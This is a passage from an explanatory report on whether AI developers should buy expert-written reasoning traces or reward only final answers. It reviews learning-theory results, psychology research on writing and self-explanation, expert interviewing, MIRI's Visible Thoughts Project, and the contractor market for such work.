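where H is the number of steps, n the number of attempts, N the number of candidate reward functions and C a measure of coverage. For a given accuracy, the number of attempts needed grows with H³, so doubling the number of steps multiplies it by eight. An exponential cost such as 2^H would square instead. The proof assumes that the total really is the sum of the step rewards and that the true reward function is among the candidates.

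Coverage describes how well the data represent the strategy that the learner wants to evaluate. For every possible step in every situation, we divide how often the strategy would take that step there by how often the step appears there in the data. C is the largest of these ratios. If a good strategy relies on steps that rarely appear in the data, C is large and the theorem gives only a weak guarantee.

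### Why both sets of results can be true

The size of C depends on what counts as a situation. If the situation in the ten-step problem is just the step number, the right choice at each step appears in half of the attempts. A perfect strategy always makes that choice, so C is 2. If the situation includes everything written so far, the right tenth step after nine right ones appears in 1 attempt in 1,024, so C is 1,024.

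Language models belong in the second case, because they choose each token based on all the text before it. When Jia and colleagues apply their analysis to a method that trains on preferences, they acknowledge that if the situation is the whole text, covering single steps is essentially the same as covering whole attempts. So the theorem does not help a model whose attempts all fail. Step rewards for the same attempts would leave the same gap, since nobody can grade a tenth step that no attempt reached. The advantage of grading steps in the ten-step problem came from collecting new attempts after the early steps had improved.

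The theorem does not contradict the results on traces. The answer-only learner that Joshi and colleagues study never sees any steps, while the one in the theorem sees every step of every attempt and lacks only the grades for those steps. The theorem also covers only the amount of data needed, not the computing time, and parity shows that a learner can have enough data and still face an infeasible search. Jia and colleagues suggest that any measured advantage of step supervision probably comes from the limits of current algorithms.

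*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, studies learners that gather new attempts as they go. With good coverage, totals again did almost as well as step rewards. But the paper also constructs two-step problems, with rewards that depend on d unknown numbers, where the number of attempts needed grows roughly with d² when learning from step rewards and exponentially in d when learning from totals.

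Jia and colleagues also analyze a way to produce step rewards without a human grader. The model finishes the solution many times from before a step and many times from after it, and the step's reward is the change in the success rate. They prove that rewarding this change, a step-level relative of the advantage in GRPO, leads to the same best strategy as the original reward. Rewarding the success rate itself can lead to a worse strategy, because a trace can then collect reward repeatedly for staying in a position that was already good. Both methods require the model to succeed occasionally, because otherwise every estimate is zero.

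### Deciding whether to pay for steps

The easiest check is to let the model try a sample of the problems, say 32 times each. If it gets both correct and incorrect answers on most problems, rewarding only final answers can reinforce the successful attempts, and experts' written reasoning may add little. If nearly every attempt fails, it's worth finding out where they go wrong.

Grading should help when a model's mistakes are scattered over many steps, each of which it often gets right, because the model already produces the right steps and needs to learn which ones they are. If the model never gets a particular step right, it needs a written trace that shows that step, since a grader could only keep marking its attempts wrong.

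A high success rate can mislead if the answers are easy to guess, as on yes-or-no questions. To check, an expert can read a few dozen attempts that reached the right answer and count how many contain a wrong step. If many do, supervising the steps would expose errors that checking only the answers would miss.

Each step must also follow from the text before it, so that a model can learn from it. Running totals meet this requirement, but a memo that states a conclusion and then gathers arguments for it may not. Paying an expert for the intermediate results is unnecessary if a program can compute them, as it can for parity.

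The choice then depends on price. If a trace costs 50 times as much as a checked answer, buying traces would make sense in the simulation with string-reading machines, where each trace was worth hundreds of answers, but not in the threshold simulation, where each was worth about five. Developers can't calculate how many answers a trace is worth for a real task, because nobody can list every rule that a language model might learn. They can estimate it by spending the same small budget on traces and on checked answers, training a copy of the model on each, and comparing the results.

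## Whether writing out reasoning improves people's own analysis

Developers have to pay experts for the time they spend writing traces. If writing a trace also improved the expert's own answer, that benefit would offset part of the cost. Psychologists and education researchers have long studied closely related questions, such as whether students learn more when they write or explain, and whether doctors, intelligence analysts and forecasters judge better when they set out their reasons.

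Most of the research measures whether writing out reasoning helps the writer, which is a separate question from whether it helps whoever learns from the text. A student can clear up a confusion by scribbling half a page that nobody else could follow, and a teacher may learn nothing from writing a solution that helps a whole class.

### Writing to learn

*The effects of school-based writing-to-learn interventions on academic achievement* (Bangert-Drowns, Hurley and Wilkinson, 2004) combined the results of 48 school programs. According to Viechtbauer's *Studies on the Effectiveness of Writing-to-Learn Interventions*, each program had one group whose lessons included more writing and another with conventional lessons. Researchers compared the groups' exam scores, grades or similar results. On average, the groups with more writing did better, with an effect size of 0.26.

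A standardized effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. It lets researchers compare results from tests with different scales. On an exam with a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect size of 0.26 is about 4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the writing group scores higher than about 60% of the students who had conventional lessons. Researchers call the measure d, or g when they correct it for small samples, and conventionally treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

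Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay (2020), in *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics*, found much the same in 56 experiments with students from first to twelfth grade, with an average effect of 0.30. They left out studies in which the two groups had different amounts of teaching time or covered different content, so extra lessons can't explain the gain. The effect did not depend on the subject. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through Writing* (2023), a summary of the results from the Technical University of Munich, lists 0.31 for both science and social studies and 0.32 for mathematics.

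The two reviews differ on what kind of writing works best. Bangert-Drowns and colleagues found larger effects in longer programs and where teachers prompted students to reflect on what they did and didn't understand. They found smaller effects in grades 6 to 8 and for longer assignments. Graham and colleagues found no feature of the writing that reliably changed the size of the effect. In their review, argumentative texts had an average effect of 0.42 and informational ones 0.34, but only seven experiments used argumentative texts, and the margins of error overlap almost completely.

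Nückles, Hübner and colleagues (2014) studied students who kept learning journals with written prompts. As the students improved, the prompts began to interfere with what they would have done on their own. Gradually removing the prompts reduced the problem. A template that helps a beginner may therefore hinder an experienced writer.

### Explaining to oneself

A second line of research began with students who explained things to themselves without being told to. In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues had students talk aloud while studying worked-out solutions to mechanics problems. They then compared the students who later solved new problems well with those who did poorly.

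The good students explained more, and more accurately. *Learning From Examples Via Self-Explanations* reports that they were also better at noticing when they had misunderstood something, and that this usually led them to work out an explanation. The poor students reread the examples to find one they could copy. The chapter version describes the explanations as supplying tacit knowledge about the actions in the solution. For instance, a physics textbook might show a force split into two components and leave the reader to work out why.

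Nobody had assigned these students to explain, so the good ones may simply have known more physics. To address this, a 1994 experiment by Chi and colleagues gave 24 eighth-graders a 101-sentence passage about the circulatory system and asked 14 of them to explain each sentence after reading it, according to the 2026 review *Relational Reasoning and Educational Applications*. The others read the passage twice. The explainers understood more, but they also spent about twice as long on the passage.

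By 2018, Bisra and colleagues could combine 69 such comparisons, with 5,917 participants. The average effect was 0.55, about twice that of the school writing programs. The size depends heavily on the comparison, as Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) shows in its breakdown of the results:

| Comparison or task | Effect size | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Against no additional explanation | 0.67 | 41 |
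| Against an explanation given to the student | 0.35 | 6 |
| Against another learning technique | 0.30 | 7 |
| Explainers spent more time | 0.72 | 16 |
| Both groups spent equal time | 0.41 | 5 |
| Explaining a text | 0.79 | 14 |
| Explaining while solving problems | 0.48 | 20 |
| Explaining worked examples | 0.36 | 8 |

Extra time probably explains some of the headline figure, but the difference between 0.72 and 0.41 was not statistically significant, and most of the studies didn't report how long each group took. In mathematics, there is also much less evidence for gains in ordinary classrooms, or for lasting gains, than for gains on a test right after the exercise.

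The 0.35 in the second row is the most relevant figure for comparing writers with readers. Students who explain something may benefit from the content of the explanation as well as from producing it. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* raises the objection that they might learn just as much if someone gave them the explanation. Hausmann and VanLehn tested this with physics students. *Creating visual explanations improves learning* (Bobek and Tversky, 2016) reports that students who produced their own explanations did better than students who paraphrased ones they were given, including on an exam 29 days later. So some of the benefit comes from producing the explanation, and people who only read it don't get that benefit.

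Written reasoning may still help the people who read it, even if writing it doesn't help the writer. Dyer, Hudon and colleagues (2015), in *Example-based learning*, had 91 physiotherapy students study written reasoning about which treatment to choose for a patient. The students filled in the last steps of some examples. Afterward, one group explained the material to themselves, another completed a partly finished diagram of the concepts, and the third studied a finished diagram.

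Students who self-explained were better at applying the reasoning to new cases, scoring 63.2% against 53.3% for those who studied a good diagram someone else had made, an effect size of about 0.6. But the students who studied the diagram did better on a test of the concepts, scoring 68.8% against 52.2%, an effect size of about 0.8.

### Speaking and writing

Many studies of self-explanation recorded speech, and one experiment by Hoogerheide and colleagues suggests that their results may not carry over to writing. University students read a text about syllogisms. Some then explained it to an imaginary fellow student, either on video or in writing, while others studied the text again. Jacob, Lachner and Scheiter (2021) report in *Does increasing social presence enhance the effectiveness of writing explanations?* that explaining aloud beat restudying by 0.43, while explaining in writing beat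 it by only 0.19, which was not statistically significant.

A direct comparison in the experiment found no significant difference between speaking and writing. Writing did better on the questions about concepts, with an effect of 0.39, but the 95% confidence interval, from −0.04 to 0.81, includes both no benefit and a large one.

In *Learning by writing explanations*, Lachner, Jacob and Hoogerheide (2021) pooled this experiment with others in which students explained something to an imaginary student. For conceptual knowledge, the average effect was 0.34 for speaking and −0.07 for writing, a significant difference. Only six of the 23 comparisons involved writing, and four of those came from the same small group of researchers. Speaking and writing did not differ significantly on tests where students had to apply what they had learned to something new.

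Researchers have proposed several explanations for the gap between spoken and written explanation. Writing may take more effort, because the writer has to produce an orderly text as well as think. Writers may also feel less as if they are talking to somebody, and so give fewer examples and elaborations. Jacob and colleagues tested this second idea with 137 university students who had read a text about immunology. Some explained it aloud, some wrote in a text editor, and some wrote in a mock messenger chat with a student called Lisa, who had a profile picture. The rest tried to recall the text. The four groups learned equally well, which counts against the idea that a stronger sense of the reader would make written explanation more effective. But speaking had no advantage in this experiment either, and with about 34 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small one.

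Students who explain material may learn from it only because they have to recall it. *The Retrieval Practice Hypothesis in Research on Learning by Teaching* (Kobayashi, 2022) reviews the evidence for this. In the main experiment, by Koh and colleagues, students who made a teaching video from memory did no better than students who wrote down or recited what they remembered, and both groups did better than students who read a prepared script aloud. Kobayashi notes that students reading a script neither compose an explanation nor recall the material, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Recall also seems to help equally in speech and in writing, so if recall were the whole explanation, explaining aloud should have no advantage over explaining in writing.

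Who the text is for may matter more than whether it is spoken. Lachner and colleagues compared writing an explanation for oneself with writing one for an imaginary student. A laboratory experiment with 147 people found no effect of either. In a second experiment, 50 students wrote about topics from their field. Writing for themselves improved their ability to apply the material, but writing for the imaginary student did not. The researchers suggest that the students in the second experiment knew enough to explain well, whereas the participants in the first knew almost nothing about the subject. They also think that adapting a text to a reader can take up attention that the writer needs for the subject. Expert traces have to make sense to somebody else, so this one small experiment suggests that writing them may help experts' own analysis less than writing for themselves would.

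For some subjects, drawing an explanation can help more than writing one. Bobek and Tversky had 127 seventh- and eighth-graders study a bicycle pump and then explain it. Half the students drew their explanations and half wrote them. Among students who were weak at picturing rotated objects, those who drew scored 11.5 out of 16 on a true-or-false test and those who wrote scored 9.8, where guessing would average 8. Students who were good at picturing them did about equally well either way.

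### Diagnosis, argument and intelligence analysis

These studies tested what people knew afterward, but a doctor or an intelligence analyst needs to judge a particular case better, and may already know the subject well.

In *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses* (2008), Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte had 42 hospital residents diagnose written cases. For some cases, the residents gave the first diagnosis that came to mind. For others, they wrote down a first diagnosis and listed the findings that supported it, those that counted against it, and those they would have expected but didn't see. Then they did the same for alternative diagnoses. This procedure improved accuracy on difficult cases and made no difference on simple ones.

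In *Effect of Availability Bias and Reflective Reasoning on Diagnostic Accuracy Among Internal Medicine Residents*, Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010) used the same procedure to correct availability bias. Second-year residents who had recently come across a disease tended to diagnose it in cases that only resembled it. When they reanalyzed those cases in writing, their accuracy recovered.

Simply reconsidering a diagnosis seems to help much less. In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors* (2015), Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues let residents reconsider their diagnoses without such a procedure, but the residents changed few of them and accuracy hardly improved. The benefit probably comes from searching for evidence against the first idea, which people rarely do unless something makes them. For students, familiarity with the topic also matters. Dyer and colleagues cite research in which self-explanation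 improved medical students' diagnoses on topics they knew less well.

In argument mapping, an analyst draws each claim as a box and connects it to the reasons and objections that apply to it. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) followed university students through a 12-week seminar in which they mapped passages from philosophy papers. Their scores on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than a comparison group's. Graders who didn't know which students had taken the seminar also rated the seminar students' essays higher.

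That is a large effect for a single course, and the skill carried over to a test that didn't involve drawing maps. But the researchers did not assign students to the seminar at random, and those in it also received individual feedback every week. The result supports the whole course of mapping, practice and correction, but we can't use it to estimate what an analyst would gain from drawing one map.

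Intelligence agencies teach the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method with a similar purpose. Richards Heuer developed it at the CIA to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. The analyst makes a table with the hypotheses along the top and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, and favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

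Analysis of competing hypotheses has done poorly in trials. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) found that the method reduced confirmation bias only among people with no experience of intelligence work. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 working analysts either to use the method or to work as they liked. The analysts who had learned the method skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and the method may have made their judgments less consistent.

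*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) measured how close intelligence analysts came to the correct probabilities. Those who used a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses were slightly less accurate than those who didn't. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

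The residents' procedure and the analysts' table both make people write down the evidence against an idea. The results probably differed partly because the analysts' task gave them numbers, and marking an item of evidence "consistent" discards how strongly it favors one hypothesis over another. The residents weren't given numbers, and their lists prompted them to use medical knowledge they already had. Writing out reasoning in a fixed form can therefore make an analysis worse if the form leaves out important information.

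### Answering for the process or for the result

People who have to justify themselves may think harder. Laboratory studies had suggested that holding people responsible for how they reach a decision is better than holding them responsible for how it turns out, because worry about results can make them defensive. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) tested this over ten months in a tournament for forecasting world events.

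In one experiment, more than a thousand forecasters were randomly assigned to be held accountable for the quality of their reasoning, the accuracy of their forecasts, both, or neither. The first three groups all did better than the fourth. Forecasters accountable for accuracy beat those accountable for reasoning, and the gap widened over time, probably because forecasters kept seeing results and could learn what worked even when it departed from the guidelines for good reasoning.

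Yet forecasters held accountable for their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, and observers who saw what they shared became more accurate. Forecasters held accountable for both reasoning and accuracy were more accurate than those accountable for reasoning alone, and they shared knowledge better than those accountable for accuracy alone. In this experiment, the condition that made forecasters most accurate was different from the one that best helped others learn from them.

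The comparison only loosely resembles the one between answer-only reward and step supervision. Forecasters in the process condition were held accountable for following general principles of good reasoning, but nobody marked which step of a forecast was wrong. Their questions also resolved within months, so they got steady feedback on their accuracy, which they would mostly lack if the questions took twenty years to resolve.

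### When putting thoughts into words changes them

If describing their reasoning changed it, experts' written traces could record a different process from the one they normally use. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. People who only said their thoughts aloud took longer but performed about as well as people who worked in silence. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

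Instructions to describe or explain what they were doing changed people's performance and, on average, improved it. This fits the research on self-explanation. Being asked to explain makes people think about things they would otherwise have passed over, so an explanation doesn't simply record the thinking they would have done anyway. Experts who write explanations may also leave out steps that have become automatic. Even a transcript of somebody thinking aloud is incomplete. *Analyzing Self-Explanations in Mathematics* (Salle, 2020), a study of 33 mathematics students, found that adding their notes and gestures to the transcripts gave a more accurate picture of what they had explained to themselves.

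Putting reasoning into words may hurt performance on some tasks. In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) gave people insight problems, where the solution tends to come suddenly after a change in how one sees the problem. Those who had to put their thinking into words solved fewer of these problems than others did, but did equally well on problems they could work through step by step. The researchers concluded that insight depends on processes that words disrupt.

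Later experiments gave little support to the claim that thinking aloud harms insight problem solving. Fleck and Weisberg (2004), in *The use of verbal protocols as data*, found no such harm when people thought aloud about a classic insight problem, attaching a candle to a wall. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010), in *Verbalization and problem solving*, had 80 people solve several kinds of problems, half of them aloud. Speaking did no more harm to insight problems than to others. It did more harm to spatial problems than to verbal ones. One explanation is that people who solve a problem by picturing it have to translate the picture into words.

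Preferences are another possible exception. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had ranked for a consumer magazine. The students' ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking when they gave no reasons, but only 0.11 when they first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler think people wrote the reasons that were easy to put into words and then adjusted their preferences to match.

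The jam study was small, and people who disagree with experts about jam aren't necessarily wrong. There is better evidence for a related effect on memory. Schooler had found earlier that people who described a face in words were worse at recognizing it later. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues repeated the experiment in dozens of laboratories for *Registered Replication Report* (2014). Describing the face lowered recognition by 16 percentage points when people did it shortly before the test, but by only 4 points when they did it right after seeing the face. The replication confirmed the effect for faces but didn't test the judgment of experts such as radiologists or wine tasters, who also rely on impressions that are hard to put into words.

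### Learning from another person's solution

Beginners who read worked solutions usually learn more than those who spend the same amount of time solving similar problems unaided. Researchers call this the worked-example effect and have found it across many ages and subjects. The usual explanation is that beginners working alone put their effort into guessing what to do next, and may reach the answer without noticing the general method. A worked example shows each state of the problem and the move that leads to the next, so readers can give more attention to why the move works.

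The advantage of studying written solutions shrinks as people learn more, and can reverse. Someone who already has a good method gains little from reading each step and may do better by solving problems. This expertise-reversal effect resembles what Nückles and colleagues found with journal prompts.

Worked examples might help because readers explain to themselves why each step follows. Bichler, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism*, tested this with data from 115 university students. The students had 45 minutes to study statistics and solve six open-ended problems, and about half of them received worked examples. All the students wrote down their solutions with reasons, and trained raters judged how well each student had used details of the case to justify statistical claims.

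In an earlier study with the same design, students who were given examples learned more, but not because they explained better. The 2026 replication found that better explanations accounted for part of the benefit, mainly among students with less prior knowledge or a smaller working memory (the capacity to hold and use information over a short time). Examples could also help directly, perhaps by showing students how to divide an open-ended problem into parts.

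Two studies with opposite results don't settle the question. The researchers assigned the examples at random but not the quality of the explanations, so students who explained well may have differed in other ways. With 115 people split by four abilities, the estimates are also rough. But even the earlier study, in which explanation played no detectable part, found that the examples themselves helped. A good written solution can be useful to a reader who doesn't explain it well, whether or not its writer learned anything from writing it.

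### When to ask experts to write

Writing traces for routine problems probably won't help experts answer those problems better. Learning effects are weakest in people who already know the subject, and the residents' written procedure didn't improve their diagnoses of simple cases. A developer who pays for such traces should expect the benefit to come from whoever studies them.

Writing out reasoning is more likely to help the expert as well when a case is difficult or unusual. In such cases, it makes sense to ask for a first answer, the evidence against it and at least one serious alternative, in whatever form suits the problem. A diagram may work better than prose for reasoning about a machine, and probabilities should stay as numbers. If the judgment depends on how something looks or tastes, experts can record their verdict before they write down any reasons, so that writing the reasons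 can't change it.

These precautions protect the expert's answer, but they don't ensure that a reader can follow the reasoning, because notes that help an expert think can leave out what the expert already knows. The simplest test is to give the text to someone without the expert's knowledge and see whether they can then solve a similar problem.

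## Getting experts to write down how they reason

The main difficulty in collecting expert traces is that experts leave out much of what they do when they describe it, often without noticing. Some of the clearest measurements come from surgery, where researchers can compare surgeons' descriptions with a list of what the operation requires.

### What experts leave out

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Their department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think out loud and describe steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible. Afterward, each surgeon described the procedure again from memory. A researcher then reviewed the video and asked each surgeon a series of probing questions. This kind of structured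 interviewing is called cognitive task analysis.

From the interviews, the team drew up a list of 26 essential steps and 16 decisions, such as whether the bowel is clean enough and how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. They then counted how many of these each surgeon had mentioned while teaching:

| Surgeon | Said what to do | Said how to do it | Described the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
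| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Decisions matter most for a reasoning trace, and even the most thorough surgeon left out more than half of them.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar experiment on the cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the neck that lets a patient breathe. Three experts omitted an average of 71% of the relevant clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. Prompting them in interviews raised the share of the 46 listed items they described from 44% to 66%. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* reports this as 22% more steps, but the gain is 22 percentage points, or about 50% more steps. Even with prompting, the average expert left out a third of the list, which is a good reason to interview more than one.

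The usual explanation is that experts perform a practiced skill without conscious attention, so they can no longer observe its parts. Yates and Hattie (2013), in *Experts amongst us*, call expertise a handicap in teaching newcomers. Feldon (2007), in *Implications of research on expertise for curriculum and pedagogy*, concluded that experts' free recall introduces errors and omissions into teaching materials, and that structured interviews lead to more effective teaching. The neonatal review cites a large pooled effect size (0.87) for teaching based on such interviews.

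The surgical figures come from six filmed surgeons, and there was no established list of colonoscopy steps to compare them with. Guiding an instrument through a patient is also probably more automatic than working through a contract or a proof. The often-quoted figure of 70% is therefore a warning rather than an estimate for written reasoning. Programming is a closer comparison. Arab and LaToza (2020) asked expert developers to write down one of their own strategies and had other developers try to use it. The experts could pass on what they knew, but they needed substantial feedback from readers with different backgrounds to make the text helpful.

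Unlike a surgical trainee, a language model has been trained on the textbooks and can often fill in a routine step. It is less likely to be able to explain why an expert abandoned one approach for another, since people rarely publish their reasons.

### When to trust what people say about their thinking

Prompting an expert produces more steps, but the expert may be making some of them up. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgments and offer plausible theories instead. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked.

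Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that how reliable a report is depends on what people are asked and when. People can say fairly accurately what they are attending to, and can recall it soon afterward. They are much less reliable at explaining why they did something, particularly if they never noticed the cause. The shoppers had to explain a preference, and had probably never thought about position.

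By this standard, a doctor's "now I'm checking the sodium level" is good evidence of the doctor's thinking, while "I chose this diagnosis because of the sodium level" is weaker evidence. What a contractor writes in an "explain your reasoning" box after choosing an answer is also weaker evidence.

How accurately a trace must record the expert's thinking depends on its purpose. A psychologist studying how doctors think needs an accurate record, while a developer training a model can use a reason the expert thought of afterward, as long as it is sound and leads to the answer. But if the expert actually relied on a cue without noticing it, the trace will teach the model a different method, which may work less well on new cases.

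### Choosing problems and writers

The best problems to give experts are ones that the model repeatedly fails and whose answers someone can check without relying on the expert's written reasoning. The problems should also be new, because an expert can copy a published solution and the model may already have been trained on it.

The writers should be people who still do the work and so remember the awkward cases. Teaching ability alone won't prevent omissions, as the colonoscopy study showed. Sullivan and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that two to five experts are enough for a cognitive task analysis. However, *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* recommends interviewing experts until new interviews add nothing, which typically takes more than 15 experts. It makes sense to start by having three people solve the same few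 problems. If each mentions decisions that the others left out, one writer per problem won't be enough.

### Three ways to record a solution

An expert can speak or write while solving the problem, recall the reasoning afterward, or compose a clean solution. Consider this problem: three consecutive positive whole numbers multiply to 1,716. What are they? Someone who writes while solving it might produce this:

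> I'll call them n, n + 1 and n + 2. Multiplied out, that's n³ + 3n² + 2n = 1,716, which is a cubic I don't want to solve. They're nearly equal, though, so each one is close to the cube root. 10 cubed is 1,000, which is too small. 12 cubed is 1,728, which is just over, so I'll try 12 in the middle. 11 × 13 is 143, and 143 × 12 is 1,716, so that works. Anything larger gives a larger product, so that's the only one.

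The same person's clean solution might be:

> Let n be the middle number. Then (n − 1) × n × (n + 1) = n³ − n = 1,716. Since 12³ − 12 = 1,716, and n³ − n increases with n, the numbers are 11, 12 and 13.

The clean solution is shorter, easier to check and more elegant, because the writer found a better choice of n after knowing the answer. But it doesn't explain where the 12 came from. A model trained on this text has to predict the 12 from an equation that doesn't suggest it, so it may learn to output a number at that point, followed by a claim that the number works. The rough version shows where the 12 came from and how someone gave up on an unpromising approach.

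Even the rough version has gaps. The writer doesn't say why three nearly equal numbers must be close to the cube root of their product, which is the kind of step experts stop noticing. An interviewer who asked would learn that replacing all three numbers with the middle one barely changes the product.

Writing out their reasoning as they work slows experts down and, like thinking aloud, probably suits verbal problems better than spatial ones. Speaking is faster and the result is harder to polish, but someone has to transcribe it and keep any sketches.

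Asking experts to recall their reasoning afterward suits tasks that can't be interrupted. *Dissecting cardiac surgery* (2021) showed nine specialists video clips of heart bypass operations and asked what went on in the minds of the surgeon, the anesthesiologist and the person running the heart-lung machine. It identified 137 distinct mental processes. Without a video or notes to prompt them, people forget the approaches that didn't work. They also know how the problem turned out, so they may describe a lucky guess as a deduction.

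Many clean solutions already exist in textbooks and competition archives, and researchers have even extracted reasoning from medical case reports. But turning these solutions into good training material can take a lot of work. NVIDIA, for example, put human solutions through four rounds of rewriting.

For most written work, the best compromise is probably to have experts write rough notes while solving the problem, then fill in the gaps the same day as a colleague asks them questions. Keeping the notes separate from the additions lets a developer see which parts the expert recalled afterward.

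### The Visible Thoughts Project

In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, offered to pay people to write down their thinking as they worked. It wanted to know whether a language model would become easier to understand if it learned to write out its thoughts before acting on them, and it saw greater ability as only a possible side effect (MIRI, 2021).

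MIRI chose a text adventure as the task. In a text adventure, a player types actions and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. MIRI picked storytelling because language models were already good at it and because an introspective author could plausibly explain why the next paragraph should go a certain way. Before each piece of the story, the author would write down what the dungeon master was thinking. In MIRI's sample, a student at a magical academy hears a shout. The written thoughts include that a classmate has just met a zombie, and that a friend recognizes the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The friend's next line follows from these facts. MIRI required thoughts that helped produce the story, rather than explanations written afterward.

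Each complete story, or run, was to have about 1,000 steps, with around 250 words of thoughts per step. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs that met its standard, and a further $1 million to anyone who could scale the process up to 100 more. It estimated that each run would be 300,000 words long and take a skilled author two months. That is about 7,000 words per working day, a demanding pace for careful introspection. At that length, the pay works out at under 7 cents a word for the first ten runs and half that for the next hundred.

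A partial run met the standard in January 2022. In March 2023 MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes and began paying new authors $10 a step, half the original rate. It closed the project in May 2024. MIRI's *May 2024 newsletter* (2024) explains that the group had hoped for a new kind of dataset and for somebody able to build an organization around it, but got neither. The field had also changed by then, and a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily still useful.

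MIRI never reported training a model on the traces it collected, so the outcome is little evidence of whether such traces help. It does show that collecting them can be slow, even with money available and a format designed in advance. MIRI had already tried to build the dataset privately in mid-2021 and found that too slow as well.

People still propose similar projects. In a November post, *Pay people to create high quality alignment training data*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests paying scholars and moralists from many traditions to write out how they would handle hard ethical questions, and recording long conversations because they produce text faster than essays. The post tentatively suggests collecting 2 gigabytes or more of text. At about six bytes per English word, that is over 300 million words, or more than 200 author-years at the pace MIRI assumed.

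### Who writes for AI companies in 2026

AI companies now buy expert work through brokers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, and lists programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists among the people they recruit.

Pay varies widely. In January, Fortune (2026) found Mercor advertising rates from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts, with a claimed average of $86. The company said it had hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them based in the United States. The headline of a February article on Advisor Perspectives gave a top rate of $1,000 an hour (*Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*, 2026). Bianet gives rates of $150 and above for October.

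Most of this money doesn't go toward reasoning traces. Contractors often write rubrics, which list the criteria for scoring a model's answer but don't necessarily show how to reach a good one. Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an interview with a founder of Mercor, covers why AI companies need rubrics more than raw text.

The working conditions make good traces less likely. An investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, quoted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, opens with Katya, a former journalist who answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up. A Chinese version, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes her project, in which several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, then ideal answers, then detailed criteria for an ideal answer.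 Each task took hours. Nobody told Katya which company's model she was training or what the project was for. The work stopped two days after she started, and the company soon canceled the project. The programmers in Arab and LaToza's experiment needed feedback from readers to write something useful, but people hired this way may be gone before any feedback reaches them.

### When a chatbot writes the expert's trace

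Contractors paid for difficult writing can be tempted to have AI do it. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed several for using AI. One contractor said people used AI "all the time" and lost their jobs over it all the time. This is one worker's impression, not a measured rate, and much of the work Cox describes is reviewing ChatGPT's answers, not writing reasoning traces. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

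When a contractor submits a chatbot's text as their own reasoning, even if it is correct, the buyer pays an expert's rate for distillation from a model it didn't choose, perhaps one weaker than the model it is training. The text is also unlikely to contain what the buyer wanted, a step that models don't already produce. Contractors are probably most tempted to use a chatbot on the hardest problems, where a human trace is worth the most. If some "human" traces came from a model, a researcher who compares them with model-written traces will underestimate any difference between human and model reasoning.

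Detecting writers' use of AI is difficult. The instructions Cox obtained tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and not to use AI detection software, because it is unreliable. Warning signs include repetitive words, overused dashes and suspiciously fast work. Reviewers must not tell writers which signs they noticed, since that would help them hide their AI use. A careful writer who often uses dashes could still be wrongly flagged and lose the job.

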